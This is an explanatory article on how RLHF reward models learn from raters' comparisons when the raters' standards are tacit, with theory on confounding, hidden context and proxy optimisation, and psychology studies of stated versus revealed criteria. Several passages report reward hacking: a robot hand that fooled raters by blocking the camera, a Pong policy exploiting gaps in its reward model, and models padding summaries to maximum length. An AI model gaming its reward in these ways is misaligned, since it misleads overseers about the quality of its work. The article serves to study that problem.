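# Training AI on standards that raters recognise but cannot state, and what the models learn instead

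## Raters, reward models and standards that resist being written down

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it to train for qualities they have no formula to measure, such as helpfulness or good writing. A *rater*, a person who labels, scores or compares outputs, supplies the judgments. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and its predictions guide the first model's training. The *standard* is what the raters' judgments should reflect. Raters can often apply a standard that they could not write out, so it is unclear exactly what the model has learned from them.

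The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, described teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without giving it a definition of a backflip. The researchers watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that came closer to a backflip. They made about 900 of these choices in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again.

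The team did write a formula, which took two hours and appears in *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work. It multiplies the speed of the robot's backward roll by a factor that grows with height and, more weakly, with joint effort and backward motion. A robot trained on this formula does flip, but OpenAI found the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from human feedback. This is a single demonstration that its makers judged by eye, but it shows where the difficulty lies, because the formula captured the rotation and missed whatever made the other flip look good.

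### Tacit knowledge

Philosophers call this sort of knowledge tacit, after Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962) explains that when people attend to a whole, such as a face, they rely on many particulars without attending to them, and their knowledge of those particulars is tacit to the extent that they cannot say what the particulars are. Most people can recognise a friend at a glance, even though any description they gave would fit millions of strangers. British police at the time kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even that was only one clue among others. US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart made the same admission about hard-core pornography in a 1964 opinion, writing that he might never succeed in defining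 it, "But I know it when I see it" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*).

Polanyi thought that knowledge becomes less tacit as people turn their attention to its particulars. Studies of movement, for example, can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. But he held that such studies are always incomplete, since a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover how to coordinate them. So a *tacit standard*, in the sense that matters for training AI, is one that people apply with some consistency but cannot *fully* state as rules, though they may well be able to state part of it. Each part they state, as a condition or quality that the judgment should depend on, is a *criterion*.

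### From comparisons to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to text, training language models to write summaries that people preferred.

1. Developers gather prompts, which are the inputs a model has to respond to: a question, an instruction, a post to summarise.
2. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes two or more candidate responses to each prompt. Developers sometimes take these from a close relative of the policy instead.
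3. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and records which is better. This label is a *comparison*. Some forms let the rater mark how strong the preference is, but training usually keeps only the winner.
4. Developers train a *reward model* on the comparisons. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer, so that it returns a single number for a response where it would otherwise return text.
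5. The policy writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Christiano and colleagues ran the last three steps in a loop, collecting new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changed. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. But a comparison only records which of two responses the rater marked as better. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both may be wrong.

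The label records little besides the rater's choice. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks the audience which is better. Most readers could choose within a minute, though there is no answer key. A reader who prefers the first poem for its metre leaves exactly the same record as one who prefers it for its cheerfulness.

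### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, the reward model needs some assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of responses A and B. The probability that a rater prefers A is then the logistic function of the difference between them:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

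If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A lead of 2 points gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Lambert notes that only differences count, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score wouldn't change these predictions.

Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When the model scores A 1 point above B, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the robot experiments, a clip's score was the sum of the rewards at each moment in it. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

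The Bradley-Terry model has long been used to rate competitors from the results of their games. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) observed that it remained unclear why the model should also work for converting comparisons of language model responses into rewards, especially when raters compare each response with so few others.

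The formula has no term for the raters' reasons, which matters when their standards are tacit. Suppose that raters choose the longer of two responses in 73% of pairs, for whatever mixture of reasons. A model that simply scored the longer response 1 point higher would match that rate. A model with a better grasp of what the raters cared about would predict more of the individual choices and so incur a lower total penalty. But training rewards that better grasp only to the extent that it changes predictions on the pairs in the data.

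A *classifier* learns from raters who look at one item at a time and assign it to a category, such as abusive or not abusive. The usual two-category classifier applies the logistic function to the item's own score, whereas a reward model applies it to the difference between two scores. A classifier output of 0.9 therefore means an estimated 90% chance that the item belongs in the category, without reference to a second item. Somebody has to name the category before labelling can start, often in a *written policy* that sets out what counts as abusive (unrelated to the policy that reinforcement learning trains). Raters still have to decide the cases that the written policy leaves open, so a classifier can also learn unstated criteria.

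### Four reasons why a criterion goes unrecorded

The documentation of a preference dataset may omit a criterion that plainly influenced the labels. There are at least four explanations for such an omission, and they call for different remedies, so it is a mistake to call every undocumented criterion tacit.

*The rater cannot state it.* This is Polanyi's case. Asking the rater does not solve it and may even mislead. Polanyi describes an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when the experimenters asked which syllables those were, they named the wrong ones.

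A rater may have a reason and be willing to give it, but the form only offers a choice between A and B. This may account for much of the preference data that seems to reflect standards raters can't state, and public records of how companies collect the data are too thin to rule this out. Buyers and vendors of the data agree on detailed instructions for raters, but Lambert says that people outside the laboratory normally never see them. OpenAI did publish its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They later went offline, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

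Some standards go unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. A rater who rejects an answer because it is in the wrong language is unlikely to think of listing "is in the language of the question" as a criterion. The people who write instructions for raters leave things out in the same way. *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that OpenAI asked raters who were judging summaries only to ensure accuracy. The raters preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original, which are accurate, and the models learned to copy. Presumably OpenAI thought it obvious that a summary should be more than an extract. Another sentence of instructions might have prevented this, but more instructions would not help with a criterion that nobody can put into words.

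*There is no settled standard.* *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels have no stable preference behind them. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion, and psychologists have shown that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Raters may also each have a firm standard but use the same word for different standards. "Helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Checking each rater for consistency would not reveal this disagreement, because each is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons do reflect stable preferences, especially when the responses clearly differ in quality, but they are concerned about value-laden and ambiguous questions.

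A reward model trains the same way and returns a score in all four cases. The label is a choice between A and B whether the rater was using a connoisseur's judgement or guessing, so telling the cases apart takes evidence from interviews, repeated questions, or experiments that vary one thing at a time.

### Proxies

A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that a trained model actually responds to, which may differ from the standard it stands for. It is usually some combination of *features*, which are describable properties of a response such as its length, use of lists or agreement with the user. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check", a proxy for what looks good to people rather than the real objective of solving their problems.

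An imperfect proxy can do little harm as long as people use it only to make predictions. In the invented example above, length is a crude measure, but it picks the raters' favourite in 73% of pairs. Training a policy to raise the proxy's score can do more harm, because the policy moves away from ordinary responses, in which length and quality go together, and towards whatever responses score highest. These include padded responses that were rare or absent when the raters did their work. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a similar case, in which raters tended to prefer longer summaries and the models "converged to the longest allowable length". Training turned the raters' mild preference into a fixed pattern in the policy's output, though the preference was probably not purely a mistake, since a longer summary can cover more of the original and some readers want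 that.

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises the score while the quality the score is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Two cases from 2017 had different causes. In one, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters' judgment was wrong, so even a reward model that predicted it perfectly would have reproduced the error. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. In the other case, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for the video game Pong only on comparisons from the start of training. The resulting policy sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept up extremely long volleys. This happened because the policy had moved on to a style of play that the early comparisons did not cover,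 not because the raters had been fooled.

### Writing the standard down

If the problem is that comparisons leave the standard implicit, an obvious response is to state it. A *constitution* is a written set of general principles for training or guiding a model. In constitutional training, a language model typically replaces the rater and judges responses by those principles.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for grading a response. The criteria are often weighted and written for one prompt. The grader is usually a *language-model judge*, a language model instructed to grade or compare responses. The total score can serve as the reward in training.

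Spangher, Huang and colleagues write in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) that developers now improve models mainly through constitutions, rubrics and verifiers (programs that check a response automatically, for instance by running tests on code). That makes it more urgent to know how much of a standard can be put into words.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

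Mathematical results show what comparisons could reveal about a standard if raters chose in a specified way, such as the one Bradley and Terry assumed. Studies of people are needed to test whether raters do choose that way. If changing one feature of a response changes a rater's choice, an experimenter can check whether the rater's stated reasons include that feature. Experimenters can also measure how settled the standard is by asking a rater the same question twice, or by asking many raters.

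Analyses of preference datasets identify features that correlate with winning responses. These correlations cannot show whether raters liked a response's length or something that longer responses tend to contain, nor can they show what a reward model learned from the data. Researchers can test what the model learned directly by editing one feature of a response, holding the rest as steady as they can, and checking whether the score changes. They can then train a policy on the score to see how far training pushes the feature. Systems in use, such as essay scorers and moderation filters, provide evidence of consequences outside the laboratory, but outsiders seldom have the training data needed to trace a cause.

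The closest thing to a direct measurement of what is hard to write down is a comparison of two models, one trained on raters' judgments and one given only written criteria. The *articulability gap* is how much better the first model predicts judgments that neither has seen. The gap could come from tacit criteria, from criteria that could be stated but that nobody has thought of yet, or from some accident of the dataset that the trained model picked up. Spangher and colleagues, who measure such gaps, try to rule out the other explanations but do not claim that what remains is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Trials of constitutions and rubrics test the more practical question of whether a model trained on the written version turns out better. They are most informative when the people or tests that judge the result do not use the same written criteria.

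## Theory: what can be recovered from comparisons

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a reward model would learn from unlimited comparisons if it were flexible enough to fit any pattern in them. The data would show how often raters choose one response over the other in every pair they compared. Training would find scores that reproduce those frequencies through the Bradley–Terry formula if such scores exist. Otherwise it would find the closest fit, giving most weight to the pairs that raters compared most often. This guarantee does not extend to pairs that nobody compared.

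Even the size of a score difference is ambiguous, because it measures the gap between two responses relative to the noise in raters' judgments. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that multiplying the gap and the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. If 60% of raters prefer A, the two responses may be nearly equal, or A may be much better and the raters may have been skimming, a possibility that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) formalises. A learner must still infer the standard from these frequencies, and even an ideal learner can get it wrong.

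### Confounded features

Suppose raters always choose the better of two responses, and the better response is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. A model that has learned only to choose the longer response matches the raters on 90% of the training pairs, and on 90% of the test pairs if they come from the same source. High accuracy therefore does not show that the model learned the raters' standard.

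A score below 100% doesn't show that a model has failed to learn the standard, because real raters make mistakes and nobody knows their error rate in advance. A model that had learned the standard would score 100% here, but if raters picked the worse response 10% of the time, it too would score 90%.

Length and quality are *confounded* in this data, meaning that they vary together so closely that it is hard to separate their effects. Pairs on which the two hypotheses disagree would separate them:

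| New pair | Prediction of "choose the better" | Prediction of "choose the longer" |
|---|---|---|
| The better response is longer | The longer | The longer |
| The better response is shorter | The shorter | The longer |
| Equal quality, different lengths | No preference | The longer |
| Equal length, different quality | The better | No preference |

A model may have learned a mixture of quality and length. Pairs that differ in only one of the two show how much weight the model gives to that one.

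At 90% overlap, the shorter response is better in 1,000 of the 10,000 original pairs, so the ideal learner could eventually separate the hypotheses. At 100% overlap there are no such pairs, and more data from the same source would not help. Even at 90% overlap, if raters have a 10% error rate, half of their choices of the shorter response are mistakes. If a developer checked accuracy on only those choices, a model with a perfect grasp of the standard would match just half of them. It is better to collect new pairs in which the shorter response is better as often as the longer one.

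The video game CoinRun is a simple case of complete overlap. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how the coin that players must collect is always to the right, so a system can learn to run right when its designers wanted it to get the coin. Moving the coin would show which goal it had learned.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured what happens when two criteria partly overlap in the training data. They used responses from UltraFeedback, which are rated from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions, and generated preference labels by weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs that differed in how strongly the two ratings were correlated. When the correlation was 0.9, accuracy was 67.6%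 on new pairs of the same kind but 57.8% on pairs where the ratings tended to move in opposite directions. With no correlation in training, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. Accuracy on pairs of the same kind differed little between the two cases, so ordinary testing would hardly have revealed the problem. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, which suggests that the problem is not unusual.

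Confounding can also arise because companies often collect comparisons from the users who wrote the prompts. Medical experts, for example, may ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon, and a reward model could wrongly predict that other users would like them too. In a simulation by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, one group of raters judged helpfulness and saw only requests for assistance, while another judged harmlessness and saw only attempts to elicit harm. The reward models were given the objective behind each label, but their accuracy still fell to just under 55% when they predicted one group's choices on the other group's prompts.

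Raters also judge what they believe they are seeing. The raters who praised a robot hand for seeming to grasp an object applied the right standard but were mistaken about what the hand had done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) shows that a developer who knew what the raters believed could attribute their praise to grasping rather than to the hand's position. Some ambiguity about the raters' values may remain, but it disappears if their beliefs range widely enough over the combinations of features that can occur.

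Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting pairs chosen to vary the features in question. This suits tacit standards fairly well, because raters can judge the new pairs as they judged the old ones, without stating the standard. But somebody has to think of each rival feature, and pairs that separate quality from length may still leave quality confounded with a confident tone.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

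Confounding can mislead a reward model even when all raters share one standard, and differing standards create another problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This usually includes the rater's identity and the criterion the rater applied. The reward model has to merge choices made by different raters using different criteria into one score for each response.

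Take a response X and an alternative Y. Compared with Y, X benefits 70% of raters by 1 unit each and costs the other 30% 10 units each. On average X is worse:

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-10) = -2.3$$

If all raters pick the response that suits them, X wins 70% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit then puts X ahead by

$$\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$$

The fit would be the same whether each member of the minority lost 1,000 units or a tenth of a unit. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the students who need them.

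The fit follows the majority when there are two responses, and the *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule, when there are more. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative drawn at random from the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training on data with hidden context ranks responses in order of Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Training raises a response's score if the response wins more often than the model predicts, and lowers it if the response wins less often. The scores stop changing only when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the order of the scores must match the order of the actual win rates.

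In the proof, each response's score can be set independently of the others. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues describe constructed cases in which every rater prefers one of two responses, but a reward model that adds up weighted features ranks the other higher.

Borda counts also depend on which alternatives are in the pool. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half the raters value three responses at 6, 1 and 4 and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, and it outranks the first when the third makes up 2% of the pool. If that share rises to 4%, the first response overtakes the second, though nobody's preferences have changed. The first response beats the third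 more often than the second does, so adding copies of the third raises the first relative to the second.

In another of their examples, a third of raters strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have a higher average value than medium ones, but the medium length ranks first. Where people's tastes are strong and opposed, as they are for good writing, this is a reason to expect training to favour bland responses that few raters mind.

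How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response, so ordinary noise does little harm. But they also show that no method using only comparisons ranks responses by average benefit in every case, even with unlimited data. Average benefit isn't obviously the right target, though, since it requires a common scale for different people's gains and losses, and it can let whoever has the most extreme preferences determine the ranking.

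Raters who waver reveal a little about how much they care. Suppose the raters in the 70/30 example chose with the probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula. The majority, who have only 1 unit at stake, would choose X just 73% of the time, while the minority would almost never choose it. X would then win 51% of comparisons and still lead, though by only 0.05. The minority's choices would be almost the same whether they stood to lose 10 units or 20. Halpern and colleagues explain that because choice probabilities level off in this way as the stakes grow, average benefit is impossible to identify reliably, even with just two responses.

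### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a distribution of scores for each response. In one version it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A response that divides raters can then get a wide distribution, where an ordinary reward model would give it a middling score.

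The team tried this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged helpfulness in one half of the comparisons and harmlessness in the other. They did not tell the model which half a comparison came from. When they trained on both halves together, the responses accounted for 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness half alone and 77% for the harmlessness half. The drop was a correct sign that the input lacked relevant information, in this case which half each comparison came from.

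A developer can use the distribution cautiously by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. The team tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer first in 25.1% of cases, while a distributional model that used the lowest 1% point did so in 13.4%. The distributional model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from the cautious scoring, because without it the two distributional models ranked the harmful answer first in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary model did.

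A distribution can't add information that the labels lack. In the 70/30 example, any pair of distributions in which X beats Y 70% of the time fits the data perfectly, however much the minority stands to lose. A wide distribution doesn't show who objects to a response or why.

A split among raters may not show that anyone has a firm objection. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a 50/50 split can come from two equal camps with firm opposite views, from raters who all waver, or from raters who have no preference but have to choose. One anonymous label per rater cannot distinguish these cases. Asking each rater the same question twice would reveal the camps, because raters with firm views would give the same answer both times. An option to abstain would show how many raters had no preference.

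Asking each rater for more than a single comparison can recover more about their preferences. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about the form those preferences take. Numerical ratings would reveal average benefit directly if all raters used the scale in the same way, but Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores.

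### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also do harm through what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that optimises a proxy covering only some of the attributes people care about. They assume that:

- people's utility rises with every attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so that beyond some point one can rise only if another falls;
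- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall very low;
- the system keeps going until the proxy approaches its maximum.

Lowering an attribute that the proxy omits does not reduce the proxy score, and it frees resources for the attributes the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of utility, optimisation ends below that level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This includes the starting level, so people can end up worse off than if the system had done nothing.

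Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. None of the four can go below zero, and their squares can total at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, by which point utility has fallen to 14.1. If the system had started at 0, 0, 6 and 6, utility would still have ended higher than it began, which is why the theorem assumes that the omitted attributes can fall very low.

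The assumptions fit language models unevenly. Some qualities of a response compete. A reply can't be both exhaustive and brief, and it can't both agree with a mistaken user and correct them. Other qualities improve together, as when a policy understands questions better and so becomes more accurate and more useful. A policy early in training is probably far from the point where improving one quality means worsening another, so even a poor proxy may improve it for a while. How low an omitted quality can fall also varies, from a dull essay that wastes a few minutes to confident, false medical advice that can do serious harm.

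Developers do not usually maximise the score alone. The standard training objective also penalises moving away from the starting model. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the model that best meets this objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of optimisation. The 0.85-point lead in the 70/30 example multiplies the probability of X relative to Y by 2.3 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 4,800 when $\beta = 10$.

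Moderate optimisation can therefore avoid the worst outcome, but choosing the right amount is difficult. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under fairly general conditions the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes such a change during training, with high scores corresponding to real quality early on and superficial features dominating later. To stop when the change occurs, a developer needs some measure of quality other than the proxy.

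The theorem assumes that the proxy ignores the omitted attributes completely, and this is the assumption that fits a reward model least well. Raters' overall verdicts can reflect criteria that nobody has written down, so a reward model trained on them may give those criteria some weight. A written checklist fits the assumption better, because a quality that its writers couldn't put into words gets no weight unless it overlaps with a listed one.

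Other theorems make weaker assumptions and reach weaker conclusions. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, show that a system with limited effort puts too little of it into qualities that the evaluation misses. They present this as proof that reward hacking is inevitable, but they compare the result with the best achievable allocation, and a system can fall short of that while still improving on where it began. They also assume that effort put into one quality does not improve the others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which implies that on a sufficiently rich range of policies, any useful proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward can rise while the true reward falls. The theorem does not show that training will find such a change.

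None of these theorems shows which features are confounded or omitted in a real system. The 90% overlap, the 30% minority and the neglected community well-being were all assumptions. Wang and Huang propose an index that would predict, before a model's release, which qualities training will neglect. But to calculate it, a developer needs a full list of the qualities that matter and a weight for each, and nobody can supply that list for a tacit standard.

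## Studies of people: can raters state the criteria they use?

The raters are the obvious people to ask for that list. Decades before anyone trained a reward model, psychologists asked clinicians similar questions and checked their answers against the decisions they actually made. Most people can describe part of how they judge, and how much they can describe depends a good deal on what the researcher asks them to describe.

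### Predicting experts from their decisions

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, explained how to recover an expert's criteria without asking for them. A clinician sees the same set of facts, or *cues*, about each of many patients, all expressed as numbers or ordered categories, and rates each patient. The researcher then looks for the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the ratings:

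$$J = A_1X_1 + A_2X_2 + \dots + A_kX_k$$

Here $J$ is the predicted rating, each $X$ is a cue and each $A$ is its weight. Hoffman considered a formula an adequate description of a judgment if it predicted the judgment well. He called such a model "paramorphic", meaning that it links the information to the judgment but is not meant to describe the thinking in between.

Even the weights need careful reading when cues overlap. In one of Hoffman's examples, a cue that is completely uncorrelated with the ratings still gets a regression weight of −0.57, because it helps to correct another cue. It would get that weight even if the clinician had never seen it. Hoffman therefore proposed a relative weight,

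$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i r_i}{R^2}$$

where $\beta_i$ is the cue's regression weight, $r_i$ is its correlation with the ratings, and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in ratings that the whole formula explains. The relative weights add up to 1, and the cue in the example gets 0.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) applied the method to telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Clinicians commonly believed that the diagnosis depended on the pattern of the scores, so adding up single scales should work badly. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated the profiles of 861 patients whose diagnoses were already clear, and Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses.

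The typical formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the psychologist's own ratings. Their correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31, slightly better than the 0.28 that the typical psychologist achieved. Goldberg's explanation was that people have good and bad days and may rate the same profile differently each time, while a formula is perfectly consistent. The mathematics shows how the two balance out:

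$$r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e \approx 0.68 \times 0.46 \approx 0.31$$

$$r_{\text{psychologist}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2} \approx 0.24 + 0.05$$

$R_e$ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and $G$ is the correlation between that sum and the psychologist's. $R_s$ is the 0.77 mentioned above. $C$, which averaged 0.08, measures whether the part of the ratings that the formula missed was related to the diagnosis. The inputs are averages over the psychologists, so the total only approximates the observed 0.28. The psychologists did pick up something real that a weighted sum could not express, which added about 0.05 to their correlation with the diagnosis, but departing from their own formula lowered it by about 0.07. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings, which cancels much of the inconsistency, the average did slightly better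 than its formula (0.35 against 0.33).

Similarly, a reward model may predict its raters' choices well, and apply their standard more consistently than they do, without relying on any of their reasons. Goldberg thought that researchers were probably wrong to use such formulas to explain how clinicians think. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear formulas with random weights do better than real judges, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. If so, a formula's success is weak evidence that it has found the expert's weights.

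### What people say about their own judgments

Researchers can compare the weights they recover from people's judgments with the weights those people say they use. Slovic and Lichtenstein, who reviewed research on judgment in 1971, found that the two match only in part.

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgments, and that when asked for a reason they supply a plausible theory of what should have mattered. In one demonstration, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as the reason. On this account, a stated reason can still be correct if the person's theory happens to be right, but it will be wrong when the real influence is one that people wouldn't think of.

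People can even give reasons for choices they did not make. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers then sometimes used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. People missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, an effect psychologists now call choice blindness. A rater asked to justify a comparison will therefore nearly always give an explanation, which is one reason to check annotators' explanations against the features that predict their choices.

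People may still have some insight into the criteria they use. Reilly and Doherty (1992) asked people to recognise the weights recovered from their own judgments in a set that included other people's, and found more self-insight than earlier studies had led researchers to expect. This resembles Polanyi's example of recognising a face that one cannot describe.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, point out that a poor match between stated and recovered weights can have several causes. People may not know what influences them. They may judge so inconsistently that nobody could recover stable weights. Or the researcher may have measured something other than what people meant. For example, a rater may sincerely say that she values factual answers, but a researcher who measures this by counting the numbers and capitalised names in each answer may find no sign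 of it.

### Stated priorities and rewarded features

Chen and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its participants first rated how important qualities of an AI response, such as being factual, safe or creative, were to them. They then each held several conversations, usually six. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. Afterwards, participants said how well their favourite answer did on seven of the qualities and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 scored responses.

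A computer measured twelve features of each response. Seven were meant to match the seven qualities, and five were features the survey had not covered. Chen and colleagues compared responses to the same message from the same person, and adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how many rating points went with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of these features, with the others held constant.

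| Feature of the response | Survey item it was meant to match | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpful and relevant | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists, headings and bold lines | None | +1.93 |
| Absence of defects such as cut-off endings | Well written and coherent | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Safe | +0.05 |

Length had the largest effect, though the survey didn't mention it. The median response was only 57 words, so longer ones may often have been more useful. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, length was still associated with higher ratings, but by only 1.84 points.

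The main planned test was whether people who cared more about a quality gave more weight to the matching text feature. On average they hardly did. A priority one standard deviation higher went with 0.09 extra rating points per standard deviation of the feature, with a standard error of 0.08, so the true figure could easily be zero. Helpfulness was the most likely exception, since people who prioritised it more seemed to give more weight to similarity to the prompt.

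Most of the text features were poor measures of what participants perceived, so these results do not show that participants didn't know what they wanted. The density of names and numbers was almost unrelated to whether participants found a response factual, and words of caution were unrelated to whether they found it safe. Participants did find longer responses more factual and responses with lists more helpful.

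Chen and colleagues therefore scored each model on each quality by averaging how *other* participants had perceived its answers. With this measure, stated priorities did predict ratings, and the figure rose from 0.09 to 0.93 (standard error 0.23). People who put safety relatively high, for example, tended to give relatively higher ratings to models that others found safe. When the researchers instead paired each priority with the models' scores for a different quality, the figure fell to −0.06, so participants were not simply favouring models that did well on everything.

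After each conversation, participants could write feedback in their own words, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, made before the participant had seen the responses being rated. But participants' stated priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably improve predictions of how much weight they gave to length.

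These results favour the explanation that people stated their priorities at a different level of abstraction from the qualities researchers measured, rather than that they lacked insight. Abstract statements predicted ratings when researchers measured an abstract perception, and concrete requests predicted the weight given to a concrete feature. If people didn't know what they valued, their stated priorities should have predicted little under either kind of measure. Length went unrecorded as a criterion partly because the survey didn't ask about it.

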